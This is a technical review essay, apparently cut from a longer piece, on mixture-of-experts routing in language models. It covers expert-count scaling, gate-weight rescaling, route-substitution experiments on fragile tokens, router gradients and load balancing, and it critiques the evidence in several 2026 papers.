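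They measured this with a co-occurrence matrix, in which the entry for experts i and j is the share of tokens for which both run. To compare training with a later run, they took the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' entries. They calculated this distance for a version of Meta's LLaMA2-7B with 32 small experts added per layer, trained with two running per token. As more experts ran, the distance grew, and beyond a certain point average performance fell.

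That correlation is weak evidence, because the distance has to grow with the number of running experts, whether or not they work well together. Going from two experts to six raises the number of pairs from one to 15. For the same hidden state, the top six include the top two, so each added expert can only raise the entries in the table. Anything else that grows with the number of experts, such as compute, would also correlate with falling performance.

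Their training method provides a better test. It changes which experts run during training without changing how many:

1. For each token, draw a pool size at random between the training number and a chosen maximum.
2. Put that many of the highest-scoring experts in the pool.
3. Pick the training number of experts from the pool at random, each with equal probability, and run them.

With two experts per token and a pool of eight, each pair has a 1 in 28 chance of running together, whereas standard training would always run the top two. Gu and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that favours unequal router probabilities, so that the router's ranking is clearer when only a few experts run.

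They applied this method and standard top-k training to four models, using 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, and tested the results on nine benchmarks. The table gives average scores when each model runs the default number of routed experts, half that number or double it.

| Model (default number) | Standard: half | Default | Double | Elastic: half | Default | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
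| LLaMA2-7B with added experts (2) | 45.48 | 47.88 | 48.05 | 45.68 | 48.22 | 49.00 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (8) | 35.31 | 41.35 | 41.09 | 37.81 | 41.97 | 43.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6) | 47.18 | 51.07 | 50.94 | 50.13 | 52.78 | 54.19 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B (6) | 69.64 | 71.60 | 70.96 | 70.45 | 71.75 | 72.93 |

Doubling the number of experts in the standard models lowers the average score by at most 0.64 points, and raises it slightly in the LLaMA2 model. With six experts, three times the number it was trained with, the LLaMA2 model scores 47.57, which is 0.31 below its default score and within the variation between repeated runs. These figures are milder than Gu and colleagues' description of a "scaling wall" where performance "degrades rapidly". Extra experts mostly bring the standard models no benefit. After elastic training, doubling the number of experts raises the average score by between 0.8 and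 1.4 points.

Random selection appears to cause this. When the LLaMA2 model was trained with the router term but without random selection, its score still fell from 48.68 with four experts to 48.15 with six. With random selection but without the router term, the score rose from 48.81 to 49.08. Randomly dropping some of the top experts during training, a common way to make networks more robust, did not remove the decline either.

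This supports the idea that training conditions limit what added experts can do, but it doesn't establish that the limit comes from how experts work in combination. Random selection runs experts in new combinations, but it also trains lower-ranked experts on tokens they would otherwise never have processed, so they may just become better at handling such tokens. The dropping experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it never adds an expert from outside the default route. A more direct test would train lower-ranked experts on these tokens one at a time, then check whether they also help when they run together.

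Elastic training also helps when fewer experts run. DeepSeek-V2-Lite gains 2.95 points with three experts, nearly as much as the 3.25 it gains with twelve. With three experts, the model uses only the top-ranked ones, so experts getting better at tokens for which they rank low does not obviously explain this gain. Experts trained in varied combinations may depend less on particular other experts, which would fit the teamwork account.

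*Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a related result from a simpler method, which varies the number of experts between six and ten during training. At every number tested, the resulting model did better than one trained with a fixed eight experts. With each model at its own settings, the first averaged 31.41 and the second 30.57. Giving the first model the second one's router lowered its score only to 31.29, so most of the advantage comes from the experts and the rest of the network, not from how the router ranks the experts.

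### When the gate weights cause the damage

Changing the number of experts can also ruin a model's predictions through the gate weights alone. Mixtral, Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models rescale these weights to sum to 1, while OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not, so theirs sum to less than 1. Rescaling the weights in OLMoE makes every expert's contribution larger than it was in training.

Suppose an OLMoE layer gives its top two experts shares of 0.10 and 0.06, with the remaining 0.84 spread over the other 62. Let the two experts output (5, 0) and (0, 5), and let the residual stream be (3, 1). If only these two run and keep their shares as weights, as in training, the update is (0.5, 0.3) and the residual stream becomes (3.5, 1.3). Rescaling divides both weights by 0.16, which makes them 0.625 and 0.375. The update becomes (3.125, 1.875) and the residual stream (6.125, 2.875). The experts' outputs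 are unchanged, but their combined update is 6.25 times as large, which makes it larger than the residual stream it is added to. Rescaling also enlarges the update in every later layer.

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in the instruction-tuned version of OLMoE, using perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

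| Experts run | Perplexity, training rule | Perplexity, rescaled weights | MMLU, training rule | MMLU, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.66 | 105,420 | 36.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 15.28 | 27,852 | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| 8 (default) | 10.89 | not tested | 53.9% | not tested |
| 16 | 10.75 | 88.76 | 53.1% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 12.69 | not tested | 48.7% | not tested |
| 64 | 34.44 | not tested | 34.7% | not tested |

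Under the training rule, doubling the number of experts to 16 has almost no effect on OLMoE, and even 32 does only moderate harm. Perplexity improves slightly with 16 experts, but not in the base version, before instruction tuning, where it rose from 8.38 with eight experts to 8.92 with 16 and 11.91 with 32.

With rescaled weights and two experts, perplexity is so high that the model predicts worse than if it gave each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Rescaling does less damage as more experts run, because their shares sum to more and are enlarged less. With all 64 running, the shares already sum to 1, so rescaling changes nothing and perplexity is 34.44 under either rule. An experimenter who wrongly rescaled the weights and tested only 2, 4, 16 and 64 experts would see perplexity fall at every step and conclude that OLMoE works best with every expert running.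 Under the correct rule, perplexity rises from 16 to 64 experts.

Cheng and colleagues also held the selection of experts fixed more directly. They switched off half of the experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ran only those of each token's chosen experts that were still on, without replacing the others. Perplexity rose from 9.00 to 17.21 when the remaining experts kept their usual weights, and to 258,622 when the weights were rescaled. Omitting rescaling also does damage in a model trained with it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rescales in training, switching off half of the experts and filling the gaps with others gave a perplexity of 10.90 with rescaling and 111.84 without it.

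This problem cannot explain Mixtral's decline on GSM8K. Mixtral rescales its experts' weights in training, and Shi and colleagues also rescaled them at every number of experts. Their rank-k runs are also unaffected, since a single expert with a weight of 1 has the same total weight as a normal pair.

DeepSeekMoE-16B does not rescale in training, and neither do two of the models in the Elastic MoE experiments, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Both papers give a general formula that does rescale. If the experimenters applied it to these models, the models' scores with few experts could be too low, including DeepSeekMoE's 4.32 per cent with one expert. This error would lower scores less as more experts run, so it would hide a decline at high numbers of experts and could not create one. Gu and colleagues also trained their models further before testing them, which would have let the models adapt to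 a new rule.

The best choice of weights can depend on the measure. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with six experts running had the lowest perplexity when each expert's weight was its share of the top eight experts' total, and the highest MMLU accuracy when it was its share of the top 16's total.

### Interpreting a falling curve

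When performance falls as experts are added, the larger set, combined using the router's weights, works less well than the default set. Users therefore can't get better answers simply by activating more experts. The fall alone does not show that the added experts counteract the default ones.

In Mixtral, part of the decline could come from dilution. By the formula at the start of this section, adding an expert shrinks the default update by the share g, so even an expert that output only zeros would change the prediction. Shi and colleagues could have tested for this by running the default pair at the reduced weights without the added experts. If accuracy fell just as far, the added experts' outputs would not be the cause.

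OLMoE is a cleaner case because its default experts keep their routing weights when more experts are added. For a given hidden state, each added expert contributes its own weighted output and changes nothing else in the layer. Perplexity rises from 10.89 to 34.44 with all 64 experts, and this rise must therefore start with the outputs of the other 56. As with the rank-k runs, those outputs might conflict with the default update or be close to noise. They might also be reasonable in themselves but make the total update too large.

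A flat curve is also ambiguous. If running OLMoE with 16 experts instead of 8 changes little, the eight additional experts might duplicate the first eight, or the router might give them very small weights.

An average can also hide the fact that extra experts improve results on some tasks. In the standard LLaMA2 model that Gu and colleagues trained, going from two experts to six lowered accuracy from 37.54 to 35.94 per cent on GSM8K and from 54.87 to 50.76 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. But accuracy rose on two sets of factual questions, from 57.62 to 59.53 on TriviaQA and from 25.55 to 27.17 on Natural Questions. All four scores moved in the same directions when they repeated the training with 100,000 and 200,000 examples. The added experts seem to help the model recall facts.

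## Testing other expert sets for one token at one layer

Rank-k routing and changes in the number of experts alter every layer and every token. A more precise experiment changes one token's route at one layer. Everything before that layer runs as usual, so the substituted experts receive the same hidden state that the default experts would have received. If the new route also uses the same number of experts, neither the number of experts nor errors from earlier layers can explain a changed prediction.

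The altered hidden state still affects routing in later layers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, replaced one running expert in each of two or three layers at the last token of the prompt, and recorded how much the reference answer's score changed relative to that of its strongest rival. When they held all later routes at their original choices, the average shift was 91.2 per cent as large as with rerouting allowed in Qwen3.6 and 92.8 per cent as large in Gemma4. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on later rerouting, and a change in the last layer causes none because no router follows it.

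Changing the expert set also changes the gate weights. In the four-expert example from the first section, replacing B with C raises A's weight from 0.731 to 0.881.

The weight given to a substituted expert can determine whether the substitution has a visible effect. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found the expert that most often ranks first for religious words in each middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then forced those experts to run on neutral prompts. The experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal when their gate weight was about 0.55, but had no clear effect when it was about 0.27. A single-route experiment therefore tests a set of experts together with the weights that the router's scores give them.

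### How Yoon and colleagues sampled and scored routes

Yoon and colleagues used single-route changes to ask whether the routes that trained routers choose are good ones. Their main test used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. It had five steps:

1. Let the model write several solutions to each problem, and keep one whose final answer is correct.
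2. For each token of that solution, at a given layer, put the 32 experts with the highest router scores in a pool.
3. Draw 32 alternative routes from the pool, each with eight experts, as in the default route.
4. Run each alternative in place of the default, with gate weights recomputed from its own experts' scores, and let the rest of the model run normally.
5. Record the probability that each of the 33 routes gives to the realised token.

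A higher probability for the realised token counts as better, because that token comes from a solution that reached the right answer. The score measures only the prediction at that position, not effects on later tokens.

Yoon and colleagues drew the alternatives with Gumbel-top-k sampling, which adds an independent random number to each expert's score and keeps the k experts with the highest totals. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) explains that, because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing experts one at a time without putting any back. At each draw, an expert's chance is its softmax share among the experts that remain. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that one set of random numbers is enough for all k draws, so the whole route comes from a single ranking.

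With the four experts from the first section and k = 2, this method would draw A and B 63 per cent of the time, A and C 22 per cent, and C and D 0.6 per cent. The alternatives therefore tend to include experts that the router scores highly. A draw can repeat the default route, so the 33 candidates may include fewer than 33 different routes. They are also a tiny sample of the roughly 10.5 million possible routes of eight experts from a pool of 32.

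### Confident, ambiguous and fragile tokens

Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens by the average probability that the 32 alternatives gave to the realised token. They called a token confident if this average was above 0.9, fragile if it was 0.5 or lower, and ambiguous if it was in between. The table gives their results for the last layer, with the rates that would result if the default were another random draw.

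| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | |
| Default route in first place | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Default route in the top five | 68.8% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Default route in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Probability under the default route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | |
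| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 | |

On confident tokens, the default route is the best of the 33 about half the time. It already gives the realised token a probability of 99.6 per cent, so no other route could add more than 0.4 percentage points on average. How often the default comes first may also depend on how ties are counted. Yoon and colleagues ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so many routes could tie when all of them give nearly 100 per cent.

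The choice of route matters much more on fragile tokens. The best sampled route gives the realised token a probability of 60.6 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for the default route. For a single token with those two probabilities, switching from the default to the best sampled route would lower the loss by 0.41 nats. The default is the best route for fewer than 1 per cent of fragile tokens.

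Fragile tokens are rare, however. The average gap across the three groups, weighted by their shares of tokens, is about 3.1 points. Ambiguous tokens contribute 1.6 points and fragile tokens 1.4, so nearly all of the difference between routes comes from these two groups, which make up about a fifth of the text.

### Middling, not bad

The default route ranks first among the 33 routes on 0.8 per cent of fragile tokens, compared with 3.0 per cent by chance. It also ranks in the top five less often than chance would predict, but it reaches the top ten on 36.7 per cent of fragile tokens, compared with 30.3 per cent by chance. It ranks sixth to tenth on 26.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent by chance.

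The default on fragile tokens is therefore usually a middling route. It is slightly more likely than a random route to be in the top third and much less likely to be the best. Yoon and colleagues also found that the default's probability closely follows the average of the alternatives across the whole range, which would not happen if the default were usually near the bottom.

Each alternative is a randomly altered version of the router's own ranking, which may partly explain this pattern. If some alterations raise the realised token's probability and others lower it, the default will tend to rank between them, so it will rarely come first among 33 routes even if the router makes no systematic errors.

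Yoon and colleagues described the router as "uninformative" on fragile tokens. This is nearly true of Qwen3's last layer, though the top-ten rate suggests a little information remains. On ambiguous tokens, the default does slightly worse than chance at all three thresholds.

### Other layers, texts and models

Yoon and colleagues repeated the test at Qwen3's first and middle layers, on three other benchmarks, and at the last layer of three other models. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The table covers only fragile tokens.

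| Model and layer | Text | Share of tokens | First place | Top ten | Default probability | Best probability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first | MATH | 7.4% | 4.1% | 40.5% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, middle | MATH | 8.5% | 2.9% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last | MATH | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last | AIME | 10.5% | 0.6% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 56.8% | 19.4 |
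| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last | HMMT | 9.2% | 0.7% | 37.0% | 37.5% | 56.5% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, last | GPQA-Diamond | 5.5% | 1.6% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 71.2% | 21.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, last | MATH | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, last | MATH | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, last | MATH | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

The gap in Qwen3 grows with depth, from 11.4 points in the first layer to 20.4 in the last. Yoon and colleagues suggested that this is because no later router can correct a poor choice in the last layer. The last layer's experts may also have more influence on the prediction. Engmann and colleagues found that removing one running expert moved OLMoE's residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first.

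The gap nearly doubles across the three layers, but the top-ten rates differ by only four points, so the larger gap in the last layer does not mean that the router ranks experts worse there. Most of the increase probably reflects a wider spread among the routes' scores, which raises the best score even if the default route's typical rank stays the same.

The results vary little between benchmarks, although the AIME and HMMT figures are based on ten solutions each. They vary more between models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the largest gap and is the only model whose default expert set reaches the top ten on fragile tokens less often than chance. Even on confident tokens, its default set ranks first only 4.6 per cent of the time, though the gap there is just 0.3 points.

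OLMoE fits the general account poorly. On fragile tokens, its default route ranks in the top ten 59.0 per cent of the time, almost twice the chance rate. It gives the realised token a probability of 57.3 per cent, while the alternatives by definition average at most 50 per cent. On ambiguous tokens, the default gives the realised token 95.3 per cent and ranks first 23.9 per cent of the time. OLMoE's router therefore clearly does better than random sampling from its own pool, even where prediction is difficult. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "in every case" the default stops tracking how useful a route is once predictions are no longer confident.

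Gate weights may contribute to OLMoE's result. OLMoE does not rescale them, so a route with lower-scored experts has a smaller total weight and could do worse simply because its update is too small. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite does not rescale its weights either, and its default route ranks much lower.

The alternative sets are drawn from the 32 highest-scored experts, which are a quarter of the experts in a Qwen3 layer, half of those in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and all of those in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is therefore the only one of these models whose alternatives can include the lowest-scored experts.

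*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also found that default routes gave the lowest loss about as often as expected by chance. It studied models made by combining the weights of several specialised versions of DeepSeekMoE or OLMoE. For one token in each of 256 texts, the researchers compared the merged model's own route at one layer with a few others, making seven to twelve candidates in total. The model's own route gave the lowest loss in 9.8 to 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. The tokens included both easy and hard ones. But merging changes both experts and routers without training them together again, so poor routing choices are less surprising in these models than in an ordinary one.

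To test the ranking inside the default route, Engmann and colleagues removed the running expert with the highest gate weight, then separately the one with the lowest, and compared the rise in loss. They did this at 200 positions per layer, in five layers of each of three models. Removing the highest-weighted expert raised loss reliably more in only one of the 15 cases, OLMoE's last layer, and by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. Yoon and colleagues also found that the default route did best against its alternatives at that layer.

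### Choosing the best route in hindsight

The gap between the default and the best route can never be negative, because the default is one of the 33 candidates. It would be positive even if the router had chosen as well as possible with the information it had, because the experimenter picks the best route after seeing the actual next token, which isn't available to the router when it chooses.

Suppose that two tokens are possible and the default route gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. One alternative gives 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The first alternative is best if the first token comes next, with 0.8 against the default's 0.6, and the second alternative is best if the second token comes next, with 0.6 against 0.4. In both cases, the default ranks second of the three routes, 0.2 below the best.

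Now suppose the tokens do occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The default's expected loss is 0.673 nats, compared with 0.778 and 0.754 for the alternatives. The default is the best choice before the token is known, even though one of the alternatives always has a lower loss afterwards. The results on fragile tokens look much like this, so the 20.4-point gap alone cannot show that the router made a mistake.

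This concern is especially relevant because the models wrote the test solutions themselves. When a token is sampled from the default distribution, no other distribution can have a lower expected loss on it. Keeping only correct solutions weakens the default's advantage because it favours tokens that lead to right answers, and a route that gave those tokens more probability would be a real improvement. But a correct final answer does not show that each token was the best choice, since a sentence that begins with "So" could often have begun with "Thus".

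Some realised tokens were also lucky samples. If the model gives a token a 5 per cent chance, draws it and reaches the right answer, any route that makes that token more likely scores higher, even if the more probable tokens would have worked just as well. Such tokens tend to fall in the fragile group, because the alternative routes usually give them low probabilities too. Yoon and colleagues acknowledged that their score may overstate the room for improvement in these cases. A more direct test would have the model finish the solution many times under each route and count how often it reached the right answer.

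Good and bad routes may also be hard to tell apart in advance. Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, stored OLMoE's attention data at lower precision, which slightly altered the hidden states and changed which experts ran for many tokens. Some of these changes raised the loss and others lowered it, by nearly equal total amounts. The margin between the weakest chosen expert's score and the strongest unchosen one predicted whether a route would change, scoring 0.772 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.490 at predicting whether a change would be harmful, and adding routing information from all 16 layers did not help.

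Gu called this a pilot study and did not rule out predictors that use more of the hidden state. A router reads the full hidden state, so it might learn to recognise better routes than the ones it picks now. Yoon and colleagues tried this by retraining only the last router, as the next section describes. Improvement on new problems would be stronger evidence than a gap measured in hindsight.

### From one layer to the whole model

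Yoon and colleagues tested each layer separately, so their gaps cannot be added up. A fragile token might gain 12.8 points from a better route in the middle layer and 20.4 from one in the last, but using both might gain it less than either one alone, because changing the route in the middle layer alters the input to the last. They did not establish whether poor choices in different layers compound or cancel out.

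For each of 24 questions, Xu and colleagues replaced experts in 32 combinations of two or three layers and identified the five combinations with the largest effects. They then tried to find those five by adding up the effects they had measured when replacing experts in one layer at a time. They found 69.2 per cent of them this way in Qwen3.6 and 76.7 per cent in Gemma4. Single-layer results are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to combined changes.

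Changing one layer's routes for a whole text also has little effect on accuracy. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UniPool*, replaced the router's choices with random ones, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.0 point in Qwen3-30B-A3B (from 73.02 to 72.06 per cent), 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.6 in Qwen1.5-MoE. This fits the finding that most tokens hardly depend on the choice of route. It also suggests that even large gaps on fragile tokens may seldom change an answer when only one layer's routes change.

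Shuffling the router's scores clearly lowers accuracy when several layers change together. Wang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the experts in one, four or all 16 layers of merged OLMoE models, then tested the models on 256 multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 50.78 per cent before the change. With one layer shuffled, it ranged from 48.83 to 53.12 per cent, which is no reliable difference. It fell to 36.33–38.28 per cent with four layers shuffled and 17.97–24.61 per cent with all 16. A router's choices can therefore matter a great deal across the whole model even when a random choice in any one layer would do almost as well.

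## Why training tells the router little about the experts it skips

Training adjusts a language model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. The direction of each step comes from gradients, which measure how quickly the loss would change if a parameter rose slightly. The router also learns from gradients, but in a standard mixture-of-experts model these don't depend on the outputs of unchosen experts, so the router gets no direct evidence of what those experts would have predicted. Yoon and colleagues call this a "counterfactual blind spot" and suggest that it explains why default routes are rarely the best available on difficult tokens.

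### The gradient of a router score

Let L be the loss on one token and y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x) the output of the expert layer, as in the first section. Let d be the gradient of L with respect to y, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in y rises. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradient for the score of a running expert j in three steps:

1. The gate weights sum to 1, so raising sⱼ raises gⱼ and lowers the others: ∂gᵢ/∂sⱼ = gᵢ(1[i = j] − gⱼ), where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise.
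2. The layer's output therefore moves towards that of expert j: ∂y/∂sⱼ = gⱼ(Eⱼ(x) − y).
3. Taking the dot product with d gives the effect on the loss: ∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ d · (Eⱼ(x) − y).

If moving the layer's output y towards expert j's output would lower the loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to j's score is negative, so training raises the score. An unchosen expert's score and output don't appear in y, so the gradient for its score is zero.

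Take experts A and B from the first section, with gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269, outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 2), and a combined output of (0.731, 0.538). Suppose d is (1, −1), so the loss falls if the combined output's first number falls or its second rises. A's output minus the combined output is (0.269, −0.538). Its dot product with d is 0.807, and multiplying by A's gate weight gives a gradient of 0.590. For B, the dot product is −2.193 and the gradient is −0.590. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises B's. If it moves each score by a tenth of its gradient, the gate weights become 0.707 and 0.293.

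Expert C did not run, but it would have output (−4, 1). The dot product of this output with d is −5, compared with 1 for A and −2 for B, so adding a small amount of C's output would have lowered the loss more than adding the same amount of A's or B's. If C had run as a third expert with d unchanged, the gradient for its score would have been −0.43, and training would have raised the score. Because C did not run, that gradient is zero, and it would also have been zero if C's output had been (4, −1), which would have raised the loss.

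The gradient for an expert's row in the router matrix is its score gradient multiplied by x, so this token leaves C's row unchanged. Other tokens can still change it. If C runs for a token with a similar hidden state and lowers its loss, training moves C's row towards that hidden state, which also raises C's score for the first token. C could also run for the first token if A's score kept falling until it was below C's, but this would happen because A did badly, whether or not C would do better. The router can therefore learn about an expert it skips for one token only by generalising from tokens for which that expert ran.

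Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) showed in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that each token adjusts a running expert's router row and input weights along the same direction, x. Both therefore build up a record of the tokens the expert has processed. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running experts with higher router scores also had stronger internal activations.

Ahrac and colleagues then trained a model with no learned router. It kept a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert and sent each new token to the experts whose averages were most similar to the token's hidden state. Perplexity was only modestly higher than with a learned router. Much of what a router learns may therefore be which tokens each expert usually receives, rather than whether another expert would predict better.

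### The exception without rescaling

The zero gradient holds only for models that rescale their gate weights. Without rescaling, the softmax still covers every expert, so raising an unchosen expert's score takes weight from the running ones. If πⱼ is the unchosen expert's softmax share, its gradient is

∂L/∂sⱼ = −πⱼ d · y

This gradient is nonzero, but it doesn't contain Eⱼ(x). It depends only on whether the running experts' combined update is too large or too small, and it has the same sign for every unchosen expert. In the example, the shares of C and D are 0.087 and 0.032, and the unrescaled output is (0.644, 0.474). The gradients are −0.015 for C and −0.005 for D, whatever the two experts would have output.

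The exception applies to OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but not to Mixtral or Qwen3, which rescale. Yoon and colleagues' formula assumes rescaling, so the zero it gives is not exact for two of the four models they tested. This seems to matter little, because one of those two models had the best-ranked default routes on fragile tokens and the other had the worst-ranked.

Rescaling does matter when only one expert runs, because it fixes that expert's gate weight at 1. The expert's output is then the whole of y, so Eⱼ(x) − y is zero and even the chosen expert's score gets no gradient from the prediction loss. A model that runs one expert per token needs unrescaled weights, or some other source of gradient, for its router to learn from its predictions.

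### What load balancing adds

Load balancing does produce gradients for unchosen experts. A common form adds this term to the loss for a batch of T tokens:

R = λN Σᵢ fᵢp̄ᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of routing slots that went to expert i, p̄ᵢ is its average softmax share over the batch, and λ sets the strength of the term. Training treats fᵢ as fixed, because it changes in jumps. For a token with softmax shares pᵢ, the gradient for expert j's score is

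∂R/∂sⱼ = (λN/T) pⱼ (fⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ)

Suppose experts A to D received 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the slots in a batch. With the softmax shares from the example, the weighted average of these fractions is 0.349. Leaving out the common factor λN/T, the gradient for C's score is 0.087 × (0.2 − 0.349) = −0.013, so training raises the score because C is underused. The formula contains neither expert outputs nor the prediction loss, so the gradient is the same whether C would have improved or worsened the prediction for this token.

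Load balancing can still help the router indirectly by making underused experts run more often, which gives them prediction gradients on the tokens they process. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that these extra trials don't compare two routes for the same token. The same is true of the method in DeepSeek V3, which adjusts a bias on each expert's score according to how heavily the expert has been used.

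The balancing term may also make the router's rows more alike, because it moves every row along x for every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models, each with one billion parameters and 64 routed experts, using the balancing term in one and adjustable biases in the other. At three layers, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing term, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with biases. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

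The first model also had a penalty on large router scores, so the balancing term may not account for the whole difference. The effect also does not appear in every model. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a balancing term and found an average absolute similarity of only 0.15 (*Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*).

### Retraining one router with better routes

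Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could learn to choose better routes if training compared them directly. Their method, Expert Preference Optimization (EPO), changes only the last layer's router and leaves all the experts as they are. They used correct solutions that the models themselves had written to MATH problems, 2,269 from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2,162 from GPT-OSS-20B. EPO has four steps:

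1. Select the tokens with a loss above 0.1, which means the model gives the realised token a probability below about 90 per cent.
2. For each one, sample alternative routes by Gumbel-top-k, 32 for Qwen3 and 16 for GPT-OSS, and run each through the last layer.
3. If the alternative with the lowest loss beats the current route, call it the preferred route r⁺ and the current one the rejected route r⁻. Otherwise skip the token.
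4. Adjust the router to favour r⁺ over r⁻.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that usually trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss is

ℓ = −Δ ln σ(β[ln(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − ln(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻))])

where Δ is the difference in prediction loss between the two routes, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. For each route, π multiplies the softmax shares that the router gives to the route's experts, and π₀ does the same with the original router.

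Experts that appear in both routes cancel out, so EPO changes only the scores of those that differ. Suppose the current route is A and B, the preferred route is A and C, and switching lowers the prediction loss by 0.4 nats. At the start of training the two routers are identical, so the bracket is zero and σ is 0.5. The gradient is then −0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.02 for C and +0.02 for B. Standard training would have given C a gradient of zero, but under EPO the gradient depends on how much C would have improved the prediction.

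The update changes less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters, or fewer than about 305,000 of Qwen3's 30.5 billion. Yoon and colleagues then used ordinary top-k routing to draw 160 answers to each of 60 AIME and 30 HMMT problems. For both models, pass@n (the chance that at least one of n answers is correct) was slightly higher than before the update for most values of n. They call the result a "minimal existence check" and do not present EPO as a practical way to improve routing.

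The evidence for even this small gain is limited. The confidence intervals cover chance variation in the answers to these 90 problems, but not variation between problems or between training runs. Yoon and colleagues also compared EPO only with the original router. Training the same router on the same correct solutions with the ordinary prediction loss might have produced a similar gain, so it is unclear how much the preferred routes contributed.

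They also repeated their comparison of default and alternative routes after the update:

| | Original router | Updated router, same texts | Updated router, its own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are fragile | 9.8% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Default route first of 33, fragile tokens | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Default route in top ten, fragile tokens | 37.2% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Default probability, fragile tokens | 37.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
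| Best sampled probability, fragile tokens | 56.6% | 56.8% | 59.5% |
| Default route first of 33, confident tokens | 42.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |

The share of fragile tokens falls from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent when the updated model writes its own solutions, but by only 0.2 points on the original texts. The lower share does not in itself show better routing, because the updated model may be solving problems in ways that are easier for it, or writing more predictable text.

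The rankings on the original texts are more direct evidence. On fragile tokens, the default route ranks better than before, but it still comes first less often than the 3.0 per cent expected by chance, and it gives the realised token slightly less probability than before. Averaged over all tokens, the default probability rises only from 89.6 to 89.8 per cent. On confident tokens, the default route comes first less often than before, but this has little effect because nearly every route predicts those tokens well.

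Because the experts stayed fixed, any real gain must come from the last router. That would mean the original router was not making the best use of the experts it had. But the gain may not come entirely from running different experts, because new scores also change the gate weights of experts that would have run anyway.

EPO does not show how much of the remaining loss better routing could remove. On the original texts, even the best sampled route gives the actual next token at a fragile position an average probability of only 56.8 per cent. The experts may be unable to predict some of these tokens, and others may be unpredictable because the text could have continued in several ways. The router, a single matrix multiplication, may also be too simple to identify the best route from the hidden state. Retraining the experts or using a larger router would help separate these explanations.

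### Giving skipped experts a gradient

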